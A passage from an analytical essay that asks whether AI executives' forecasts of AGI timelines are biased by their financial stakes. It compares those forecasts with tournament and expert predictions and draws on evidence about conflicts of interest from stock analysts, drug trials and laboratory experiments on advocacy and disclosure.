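One of the eight was right, one was half right, one was a near miss and five were wrong. The score depends on the choice of predictions. In February 2025 Altman also said that an OpenAI model might become the world's best competitive programmer by the end of the year. That September, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, one more than the best human team. Replacing his remark about agents with this one would raise the number of correct predictions to two.

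The exact wording matters too. One panel member, quoted by Murphy and colleagues, took Amodei's forecast about code to mean 90% of all coding in the United States and called it "a fantastic dud". Amodei hadn't said whose code he meant. He was badly wrong on the panel member's reading but close on a narrow one. Altman said "may", so his forecast can hardly be proved wrong, but Musk's can be because he said "for sure".

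All of the misses came from expecting something too soon, but the wording of the predictions makes that nearly inevitable. A prediction that something will happen by 2025 is wrong only if it happens later or never. If it happens in 2023, the prediction counts as a success, even though progress was faster than the forecaster expected. Testing whether executives tend to expect things too soon would require their median dates or probabilities, which they seldom give.

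Insiders can also underestimate how fast AI will progress. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, told Fridman that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. Jensen Huang, the chip vendors' best-known forecaster, can't be scored yet because the deadlines for his predictions about AI passing human tests are in 2028 and 2029.

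### Forecasters with little at stake

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. It ended on 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, the superforecasters' median date for an AI system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three other tests of general ability was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, which used a different definition, the superforecasters gave an earlier date than the experts.

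The Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* in September 2025. Both groups had been much too slow about AI. They had given these probabilities to what then happened:

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Level AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Level AI reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
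| Level AI reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the AI experts gave each of the four outcomes less than a 50% chance, and all four happened, though the AI experts were less far off. Many of these experts were closer to the industry than the superforecasters were, so they may have had more of a stake as well as more knowledge. The superforecasters had qualified by forecasting events such as elections and wars, where it is usually right to predict no dramatic change.

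Academics and other researchers made similar errors. The careers charity 80,000 Hours judges in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that AI researchers' estimates have historically been too pessimistic. As an example, it cites a 2022 survey in which researchers didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 expected it to take until 2050 for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without human help.

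The Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with AI in November 2026. LEAP reports that about fourteen months earlier, 277 experts on the institute's panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. By the same right-or-wrong standard, their forecast for 2040 was right and the other two were wrong.

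A common way to score a probability forecast is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The panel scores 0.16 for 2040, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.81 for 2027. A single proof decides all three scores, so they shouldn't be counted as separate failures. Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so one surprise doesn't show that the experts reasoned badly, though this one is harder to excuse alongside the four from the 2022 tournament.

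Several panel members thought the early dates were almost impossible because the prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award. Others doubted that current AI could be creative enough. Seventeen forecasters on the website Metaculus answered a stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which required the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Their median forecast was December 2035.

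Industry professionals gave much the same probabilities as everybody else on the panel, so working close to the technology gave them no visible advantage on this question. But the panel's forecasts weren't fully independent of the industry. LEAP notes that members who gave high probabilities often cited Hassabis's remark that DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems, and treated it as strong evidence. He meant the problem about the equations of fluid flow. His forecast apparently missed, but it moved people with no stake of their own towards higher probabilities, which turned out to be more accurate.

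The panel may have underestimated progress again in 2026. In April and May the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI system would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The best system was at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, with the survey still running, the evaluator METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That was 84% of the increase the experts expected by December.

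Disinterested forecasters haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress, however. Zhang and colleagues used forecasts that researchers had made in 2016 and 2019 to simulate how many milestones AI should have reached by January 2022, then compared the results with the real number. In about 95% of the simulations for the 2016 forecasts, and 84% of those for 2019, AI reached at least as many milestones as it had in reality, so researchers had if anything been slightly too optimistic. For example, they expected AI to beat the best human players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds around 2022, but it still couldn't. Nobody had tested AI on some of the other milestones, so the true count may have been higher. Even so, a critic writing in early 2022 could reasonably have accused AI researchers of hype, though the same kind of forecast looked too conservative a few years later.

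People with short timelines did well in at least one recent forecasting exercise. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 on tests related to AI research were mostly on target. Three quarters of them also gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, so they were hardly promoting the industry. Their success shows that people can expect rapid progress, and forecast the next year accurately, without a commercial motive.

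### Accurate and biased at once

Executives have mostly been too early on the predictions scored here, and disinterested forecasters have mostly been too late since 2022. These errors don't show that the truth lies halfway between the two groups, and AI's rapid progress doesn't settle the argument in the executives' favor. Bias is the distance between a forecast and what the forecaster's evidence supports, whereas accuracy also depends on what happens after the forecast is made.

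Suppose the evidence supports a date of 2035 for some milestone. A disinterested researcher forecasts 2035, but a chip executive with the same evidence forecasts 2029 because an early date helps sales.

| Milestone arrives | Researcher's error | Executive's error | Executive's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 7 years | 1 year | 6 years |
| 2035 | None | 6 years | 6 years |
| 2045 | 10 years | 16 years | 6 years |

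If the milestone arrives in 2028, the executive's forecast will look accurate and the researcher's will be seven years too late, but the executive's bias is the same six years in every row. The researcher's error would not be a sign of dishonesty or even carelessness.

A long record of forecasts on unrelated questions would normally separate luck from a steady lean towards early dates, because lucky and unlucky surprises cancel out. But AI forecasts made since 2022 are related. Better language models brought forward results in mathematics, programming and reading at once, so a dozen successful forecasts may reflect a single piece of luck. They may equally reflect a single insight, since the developers had seen how quickly their unreleased models were improving.

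Self-driving cars are a partly separate test, because progress there was slower than the industry had promised. Musk's forecasts were off by years. A forecaster who always favors early dates will do badly on a slow technology and well on a fast one, and executives' predictions about cars and mathematics have roughly fit that pattern. But Musk made the failed forecasts about cars and Altman made the successful one about new insights, so the difference may only show that Altman is the better forecaster.

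## Evidence from financial analysts, company managers and drug trials

Few AGI forecasts can be checked against outcomes, and an AI executive's financial stake seldom changes enough to show how it affects the forecasts. Finance and medicine offer both outcomes and varying stakes. Stock analysts and company managers publish thousands of forecasts, which can be checked within months against the company's audited results or share price. The same bank may recommend shares in one company that pays it fees and in another that doesn't, so researchers can compare the same forecaster's recommendations with and without a stake. In medicine, they can compare trials funded by a drug's manufacturer with trials funded by others.

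### Banks that recommended their own clients

When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank known as the lead underwriter sets the price and finds buyers. The bank also employs analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Michaely and Womack (1999) studied 391 US companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Analysts issued 214 "buy" recommendations on these companies within a year of their offerings, 112 from the lead underwriters' analysts and 102 from analysts at other firms.

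The underwriter's analysts had an incentive to cover a company favorably, because it might then hire the bank again. Analysts who helped win such business could earn bonuses two to four times those of colleagues who didn't. But the underwriter's analysts may also have known more than other analysts, because the bank had examined the company closely before selling its shares. If that knowledge had mattered more than the conflict of interest, the shares they recommended should have done better than those recommended by other analysts.

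| Average return compared with companies of similar size | Underwriter's recommendations | Other analysts' recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| The following year | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Over one year, shares recommended by their own underwriters did 18.4 percentage points worse than shares recommended by other brokers. The gap was still 15.5 points after Michaely and Womack adjusted for company size, industry and time since the offering. Underwriters tended to recommend clients whose shares had been falling, which suggests they were trying to support the price. Prices rose less after a "buy" recommendation from the underwriter, so investors may have suspected the bias, but this difference was only marginally significant and far smaller than the later gap in returns.

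Banks that underwrite many companies might employ worse analysts, so Michaely and Womack also compared recommendations within each bank. At 12 of the 14 main banks, recommended shares that the bank had not underwritten did better than those it had. If underwriting made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 150 tries.

Comparing each bank with itself controls for differences in skill, but not for selection. A company tends to choose a bank that thinks highly of it, so a bank's clients will include many companies that it sincerely overrates. Michaely and Womack asked finance professionals which explanation they found more convincing, and 23 of the 26 who replied chose conflict of interest over selection. They included 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking, even though that answer reflected badly on their own profession. The poll is suggestive,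 but it measures only what people in finance believed about analysts' motives.

The gap may also understate the effect of a stake, because the other analysts weren't fully disinterested. *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) points out that a bank that currently gets no business from a company may hope to get some. Comparisons between AI developers and academics have the same weakness when the academics hope to work for a developer.

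The poor returns on shares that underwriters recommended in 1990 and 1991 are hard to reconcile with the argument that these conflicts helped the markets. *Conflict or Credibility* presents that argument, which is that a favourable report from an underwriter could credibly convey good inside news that the company couldn't publish without legal risk.

### Optimism and promotion

An employer can bias forecasts by promoting optimists, without asking anyone to change a forecast. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) followed roughly 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. They compared each analyst's earnings forecasts with the consensus and with the company's actual earnings, and recorded which analysts moved to a more prestigious brokerage and which moved to a less prestigious one.

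Both accuracy and optimism helped analysts' careers. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down. Among equally accurate analysts, those who mostly forecast above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. For example, if 5% of comparable analysts moved up, about 9.5% of the optimists would have.

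Accuracy mattered less when analysts covered companies that their own brokerage had underwritten, and during the stock-market boom of 1996 to 2000. Hong and Kubik also found slightly weaker evidence that optimism mattered more during the boom. A similar but weaker pattern appeared in how brokerages chose which of their own analysts would cover the most important companies. Hong and Kubik had no data on pay or on the employers' reasons, so they can't show that any brokerage rewarded optimism deliberately. But if brokerages preferred analysts who helped to sell shares, that would explain why the pattern was stronger when they had more shares to sell.

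Promotion that favors optimists works like the selection of optimistic founders, except that it continues throughout a career. The senior people will be optimists even if each of them has always been sincere. Brokerages could also reward accuracy, because they could check forecasts against earnings reports, but an AI company deciding who should speak about AGI has no comparable record.

### Analysts who "speak in two tongues"

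An analyst's "buy" recommendation can reflect either sincere optimism or salesmanship. In *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009) distinguished the two by also examining analysts' forecasts of the company's next earnings. Managers like enthusiastic recommendations, but shortly before announcing results they prefer low earnings forecasts that the company can beat.

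Suppose other analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share. An analyst who is sincerely enthusiastic might issue a "strong buy" and forecast $1.05. One who wants to please the managers might also issue a "strong buy" but forecast $0.97, so that earnings of $1.00 look like good news. A reader could tell the two analysts apart only by their forecasts.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar applied this test to US recommendations and forecasts from 1994 to 2002. Analysts whose employers had underwritten a company's shares gave it better recommendations than other analysts did, but lower earnings forecasts. Among these affiliated analysts, the ones with the most positive recommendations made the most negative forecasts. Unaffiliated analysts' recommendations and forecasts leaned weakly in the same direction.

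An analyst could sincerely expect a poor year followed by an excellent decade, and would then also issue a low forecast and a high recommendation. Malmendier and Shanthikumar therefore built a second measure that included forecasts of long-term growth. Even among unaffiliated analysts, between 44% and 76% showed strong strategic distortion, depending on the measure. Analysts who had distorted strategically before were likely to do it again.

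The two kinds of opinion reached different audiences. Large investors discounted the inflated recommendations, while small investors took them at face value. An analyst could therefore please managers and attract small buyers without misleading large investors much. *The cost of speaking in two tongues* (Xing and Li, 2019) found that analysts who did this made less accurate forecasts for the companies concerned, but were more likely to keep their jobs or avoid demotion the following year.

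AI executives also address audiences that want to hear different things. If an executive told investors to expect AGI in two years but told legislators that it was too distant to regulate, using the same definition both times, sincere optimism couldn't explain both statements. Giving both audiences the same date, however, wouldn't prove that the executive was sincere. Malmendier and Shanthikumar stress that their test can reveal exaggeration but can't rule it out, because an analyst who exaggerates may also be sincerely optimistic, and the optimism can hide the exaggeration.

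### After the 2003 settlement

In April 2003 ten large investment banks settled allegations by US regulators that they had let their banking business influence their research. They agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in total and to separate their research and banking departments, so that bankers could no longer help set analysts' pay. The findings of Michaely and Womack, Hong and Kubik, and Malmendier and Shanthikumar all come from before this change, so they may overstate the bias in later research.

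The settlement separated research from investment banking but left analysts' other conflicts of interest in place. Malmendier and Shanthikumar thought the separation might reduce inflated recommendations, but expected analysts to keep telling small and large investors different things. They cite Cowen, Groysberg and Healy, who concluded that the optimism came from brokerages' wish to generate trading, not from their underwriting. Ke and Yu (2006) found evidence that analysts, whether or not their employer had an investment bank, slanted earnings forecasts to stay on good terms with managers, who could give them better access to information.

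*Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, by Horton, Serafeim and Wu, found a bias that grew after the 2003 settlement. When analysts covered a bank that might one day hire them, their first earnings forecast of the year was relatively optimistic and their last was relatively pessimistic, which was easier for the bank to beat. They didn't treat other banks this way. The study covers only bank analysts, but it is a reason not to assume that someone who gives up one stake has become disinterested.

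### Managers who forecast their own earnings

In finance, the closest parallel to an executive who predicts AGI is a manager who forecasts her own company's earnings. She knows more than her listeners, her job may depend on what they believe, and she has some control over the outcome. Rogers and Stocken examined 955 annual earnings forecasts by 600 US companies between 1996 and 2000 in *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (2002 working paper; revised version published in 2005).

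Rogers and Stocken expected a manager's bias to depend on her motives and on how easily investors could detect it. Managers of companies in financial trouble want to appear to have a plan, because the board may otherwise replace them. Managers in concentrated industries, where a few companies make most of the sales, have a reason to sound gloomy because they want to discourage new competitors. Investors can easily judge a forecast when earnings are steady. If earnings are volatile, even an honest manager will often miss by a lot, so a large miss is little evidence of bias. Rogers and Stocken combined several signs of unpredictable earnings into one measure, including disagreement among analysts and how much the size of the analysts' past errors varied.

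Both predictions held. As earnings became harder to predict, forecasts from troubled companies became more optimistic than those from healthy ones, and forecasts from companies in concentrated industries became more pessimistic than those from other companies. Sincere overconfidence might explain the optimism of managers at troubled companies, but it can't easily explain the pessimism of managers in concentrated industries. Stocken told Knowledge at Wharton that managers who are more likely to be exposed are less likely to manipulate their forecasts.

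The average forecast was too high by 1.6% of the company's share price, or 82 cents for a $50 share. The median was too high by only 0.3%, so a minority of very optimistic forecasts accounted for much of the average. Forecasts made further ahead were more optimistic. The forecasts came an average of 191 days before the end of the financial year, and a ten-year AGI forecast looks about nineteen times as far ahead.

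Several earlier researchers had found management forecasts to be unbiased on average, but Rogers and Stocken's result shows that opposite biases at different companies can cancel out in an average. Surveys that find little difference between industry and academia have the same limitation if some people in industry gain from early AGI dates and others from late ones.

Investors were good at discounting favorable forecasts. When a manager forecast earnings above what analysts expected, share prices responded less if she had an incentive to exaggerate. Investors initially took bad news at face value, apparently assuming that nobody would invent it. But forecasts below the consensus were, on average, about as overoptimistic as those above it, so managers who admitted that earnings would disappoint still tended to understate by how much.

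The same could happen with AGI. When an executive moves his forecast from 2027 to 2029, listeners may trust the new date more because it looks like a concession. The direction of the change deserves extra weight because it goes against his interest, but the new date can still be as biased towards an early arrival as the old one.

Investors can also be too suspicious of interested forecasters. Ng, Tuna and Verdi (2013), in *Management forecast credibility and underreaction to news*, found that share prices respond too little to management forecasts at first and then drift further in the same direction. This underreaction was smaller for companies whose forecasts were more credible.

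Frankel, McNichols and Wilson found that managers' forecasts were unbiased when their companies were raising capital, a situation in which the threat of lawsuits is severe. Rogers and Stocken therefore did not test whether raising capital leads managers to exaggerate. They also excluded vague forecasts, such as a manager's remark that she is "bullish" about the year, because investors can't easily check them against the results. That rule would have excluded most public statements about AGI.

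Kasznik, whom Rogers and Stocken cite, found evidence that some managers issue an earnings forecast and then adjust their accounts to match it. Auditors limit how much they can adjust. An executive who predicts AGI and then lowers the standard for it does something similar, but no auditor limits the change.

### Who pays for drug trials

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on whether money biases expert conclusions. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

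The review reports risk ratios, which show how many times as often something occurred in sponsored studies as in the rest.

| What Lundh and colleagues compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness that favoured the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions that favoured it | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms that favoured it | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
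| Agreement between the study's results and its conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Satisfactory blinding (keeping patients or staff unaware of who gets which treatment) | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies did. If the studies were otherwise alike, about four in five of the favourable sponsored studies would have been favourable without sponsorship. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The result on harms comes from only four papers and is compatible with a large bias in either direction.

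Ordinary measures of study quality don't explain the gap. Sponsored studies were no worse at assigning patients to treatments at random, keeping track of them or reporting planned outcomes, and they were better at blinding. A company can do all of this well and still choose a question that suits it, such as by testing its drug against a weak alternative. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) says sponsors can influence results through the framing of questions, study design, analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. According to the University of Sydney's *Pharma funding biases results of drug trials* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called for tools for assessing bias that take the source of funding into account.

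An AI developer could likewise publish a careful, well-documented forecast of AGI using a definition that its own products are about to meet. Checking the method wouldn't reveal the bias, which would come from the choice of definition.

Some of the gap may arise without any bias, because companies prefer to pay for large trials of drugs they expect to work. If they choose well, their trials should succeed more often. The risk ratios don't show how much of the gap comes from good choices and how much from slanted studies. The lower agreement between results and conclusions is harder to explain this way, because it compares what researchers found with what they wrote about it.

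Favourable results remain very common in sponsored research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 industry-funded trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Doctors probably cite successful trials more often, so these percentages would be lower for trials in general. This tendency is less likely to explain the difference between the two groups.

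The gap seems to be wider where researchers have more room for judgement. Studies of whether a drug is good value for money resemble forecasts more than trials do, because they depend on assumptions about future costs and benefits. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* examined such studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, and every study sponsored by a drug company found that company's statin to be good value. Reviews of existing research also leave room for judgement. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsors, though four reviews are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

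Experiments on animals produced a contrary result. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* analysed 49 studies of whether statins protect animals' arteries, and those without company money found larger benefits. One plausible reason is that companies use animal studies to decide whether an expensive human trial is worthwhile, so inflated results would mislead the companies themselves. Yet the company-sponsored studies more often drew conclusions in the drug's favour (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28 others). If AI developers behave in the same way, their internal planning forecasts will be better than their public ones.

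### Which conditions carry over to AGI

| Field | Direction of bias | Size | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share recommendations by underwriters, 1990–91 | Towards the bank's clients | One-year returns 18 points below those on other analysts' picks | Investors' suspicion, but only slightly |
| Analysts' careers, 1983–2000 | Towards optimism | Optimists 90% more likely to move up, at equal accuracy | Employers rewarded accuracy too |
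| Managers' earnings forecasts, 1996–2000 | Up at troubled companies, down in concentrated industries | 1.6% of the share price too high on average, for all companies | Audited results, mainly where earnings were easy to predict |
| Drug and device studies | Towards the sponsor's product | Favourable results 27% more often, favourable conclusions 34% more often | Unclear; standard quality measures don't explain the gap |
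| Animal studies of statins | Results against the sponsor, conclusions towards it | Favourable conclusions in 95% of sponsored studies and 75% of others | Possibly the company's own need for accurate results |

Most of the conditions that accompanied bias in these fields also hold for AGI forecasts, often more strongly. The stakes are large, and the people who choose an AI company's spokespeople have reason to prefer optimists. Forecasts look many years ahead, and even an honest forecaster could easily be wrong by a decade, so a wrong forecast would be weak evidence about motives. Forecasters also choose their own definition of AGI. Some listeners are small investors, who didn't correct for inflated recommendations in Malmendier and Shanthikumar's data.

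The main restraints on bias in earnings forecasts are weak or missing for AGI forecasts. Investors can check an earnings forecast against an audited figure within about a year, and they can hold a manager's record of exaggeration against her. No one audits claims about AGI, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

Disclosure is also weaker in machine-learning research than in clinical trials. Most clinical trial reports name their funders, which allowed Lundh and colleagues to sort the studies by funder. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched more than 10,000 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences between 2015 and 2019. Only three contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement, although 15% to 20% of the papers by purely academic teams acknowledged a company.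 Better disclosure would help researchers compare forecasts, though laboratory studies suggest that it does less to protect the people who hear them.

Evidence from these fields therefore suggests that AGI forecasts lean towards the forecaster's interests, which won't always favour an early date. It doesn't show by how many years, because nobody can convert an 18-point gap in share returns or a risk ratio of 1.27 into a correction to a timeline. AGI forecasts may also be more biased than earnings forecasts because so little restrains them.

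AGI research also has no equivalent of the bank that recommends both its clients and other companies. An interviewer could approximate one by asking the head of an AI developer when, within the next two years, his own company's models and its rivals' models will each pass a named test. If his predicted dates turned out to be equally early for both, general optimism about the technology would be the likelier cause. If they were too early only for his own company, his stake in it would be a better explanation, although he might also just overrate his own staff.

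## Controlled experiments on people and on AI systems

Banks choose which companies to underwrite and drug makers choose which trials to fund, so researchers studying their records can't fully separate the effect of having a stake from the effect of selection. An experimenter can separate them by assigning stakes at random. If people assigned to one side of a dispute then predict a different outcome from people assigned to the other, the assignment must have caused the difference.

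Comparing predictions from two randomly chosen groups is a way to test for bias even when nobody knows the right answer, which makes it useful for thinking about AGI. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) explains that when the groups make systematically different predictions about the same event, at least one must be wrong. The gap reveals bias, although it doesn't show how much belongs to each group.

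### Predicting a judge's award

In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues ran experiments about a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the 1995 version. Two people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, knowing that a judge has already ruled on it. Each predicts the judge's award and earns a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of it. They then have 30 minutes to negotiate a settlement, one as the motorcyclist and the other as the driver.

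The driver starts with $10 of real money, and every $10,000 in the case is worth $1. Each side loses $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they never agree, the driver pays the $30,560 that the judge awarded.

Plaintiffs in the series predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did, although both had read the same pages. In the 1995 experiment, some people learned their side before reading the testimony, while others learned it only after reading the testimony and making their predictions. Pairs who knew their sides from the start settled less often. Both groups had the same reasons to bluff once they began to negotiate, so bluffing alone can't explain the difference. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information, in which people who know their side give more weight to the arguments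 that help it.

In AGI forecasting, someone who studied the evidence before having a stake in an AI company resembles the people who read the testimony first. Yann LeCun's doubts about language models deserve some extra trust for that reason. But each new model brings new evidence, and an executive who assesses it already knows which conclusion would suit the company.

The effect may be smaller than the original experiment suggested. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their side in advance again settled less often, and the way they weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the difference. But the effect was so much smaller that a statistical comparison favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful because the effect was in the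 same direction.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, looked for a way to remove the bias. They gave the case to 98 business students, whose results counted towards their grade in a negotiation class. Half the students first had to list the weaknesses in their own side's argument.

| Average for each pair | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
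| Pairs who settled | 65% | 96% |
| Legal fees | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Without the list, the gap between the two sides' predictions was about 70% of the judge's award. With the list, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. In earlier research, telling participants about the bias had not reduced it. Those participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

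### Lawyers and debaters

Money may not be necessary for this kind of bias. Spamann analysed a classroom exercise in which 391 law students argued or judged a real insider-trading case before a mock Supreme Court. After the argument, more than 50% of the students who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those who had represented the defendant. The students who had played judges fell in between. Most students had learned their role less than an hour earlier. In two of the classes, reminding half of the students to answer as "a neutral, sober observer", no longer as an advocate, made no detectable difference.

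Spamann avoids calling this bias "motivated", citing work by Engel and Glöckner showing that it continues after people give up their role and no longer have a reason to favour their old side. People may build a coherent story out of the evidence and then find it hard to see the case any other way. If so, a salaried spokesperson with no shares could become as convinced of an early AGI date as a founder with billions of dollars. Resigning might not change either person's forecast, so a forecast that stays the same after someone leaves a company doesn't show that the job never influenced it.

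Experienced speakers also persuade themselves. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign each team a side of a topical motion. Debaters shifted their factual beliefs towards the side they had to defend and became more confident in it. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of argument with the other side and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. *Self-Persuasion* (2019), an earlier version, found that debaters also became more willing to donate to causes that matched their side.

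The bias in these results looks like motivated belief, or at least sincere belief that the role produced. Deliberate lying is a poor explanation. The negotiators and debaters lost money or grade points if their predictions were wrong, and a plaintiff's prediction couldn't change an award the judge had already made. Listing weaknesses also affected people who hadn't thought much about them, but it shouldn't affect a liar, who already knows the truth.

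### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

Disclosure is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether disclosure protects people who take advice. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some acted as advisers and examined six jars of coins closely, knowing that each contained between $10 and $30. The others, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and received an adviser's written suggestion before guessing the jar's value.

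Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimators guessed too high. One of these groups disclosed this incentive to the estimators in large bold type directly under the advice, while the other kept it secret. All advisers also wrote down a private estimate of each jar's value and earned money if it was accurate, which made it possible to compare their advice with what they believed.

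| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Compared with the true average of $18.16 | $1.68 too low | $2.00 too high | $6.00 too high |
| Compared with the adviser's private estimate | Less than $1 apart | $3.32 higher | More than $7 higher |

Disclosure doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Cain and colleagues propose two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the audience to discount what they say (strategic exaggeration). They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned (moral licensing). Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both mechanisms in later experiments.

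Most of the exaggeration was strategic bias, because the advisers' private estimates were well below their advice. But advisers who gained from high guesses also had higher private estimates than those who gained from accuracy, so the incentive seems to have changed what they believed as well as what they said.

Advice given with an undisclosed conflict of interest was about as accurate on average as the honest advice, because people tend to underestimate the value of coins in a jar and the advisers' exaggeration partly cancelled that error. A biased AGI forecast can also turn out accurate if the bias offsets an error in the opposite direction.

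Disclosure raised the average advice by $4, so estimators would have needed to subtract another $4 just to offset the change. Cain and colleagues found that people who know about an adviser's conflict generally discount the advice too little. In the standard model of cheap talk, by contrast, listeners who know the speaker's bias correct for it on average. Cain says one reason real listeners may fail to do so is that they would need to know how tempting the particular adviser finds the money and how much he cares about professional norms.

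A specific number can also influence people who know they should distrust it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning $100. They first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low, and some were also told that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly affected their answers, and the warnings had no significant effect. A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2029 could influence readers in the same way, even if they know what the forecaster owns.

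### When disclosure works better

Later experiments found that disclosure can reduce bias. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three of them. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure helped when listeners received feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found that it helped when investors could punish bad advisers. Sah found that it helped in medical settings, where the professional norm is for advisers to put patients first.

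Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a very narrow range containing the true value, so anyone who went outside it was plainly lying, and the feedback often exposed the lie. In Church and Kuang's experiment, an adviser who gave bad advice was certain to be penalized if the investor requested it. Cain helped run the original study and so has a reputation to defend, but the objection is sound. Church and Kuang acknowledged that the threat of punishment would be weaker where nobody could tell bias from bad luck.

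Long-range AGI forecasts more closely resemble the original experiment, because nobody can give an executive a narrow range that contains the true date, and listeners would learn the outcome too late to punish anyone. Claims about what a model will do within six months are closer to the later experiments, so disclosure might restrain such claims more.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers in a coin-jar experiment a reputation to protect. They report that mandatory disclosure can worsen the problem of conflicted advice and may not be needed when advisers compete for clients. AI executives do compete, but mostly to sell products rather than to give the public the most accurate timeline.

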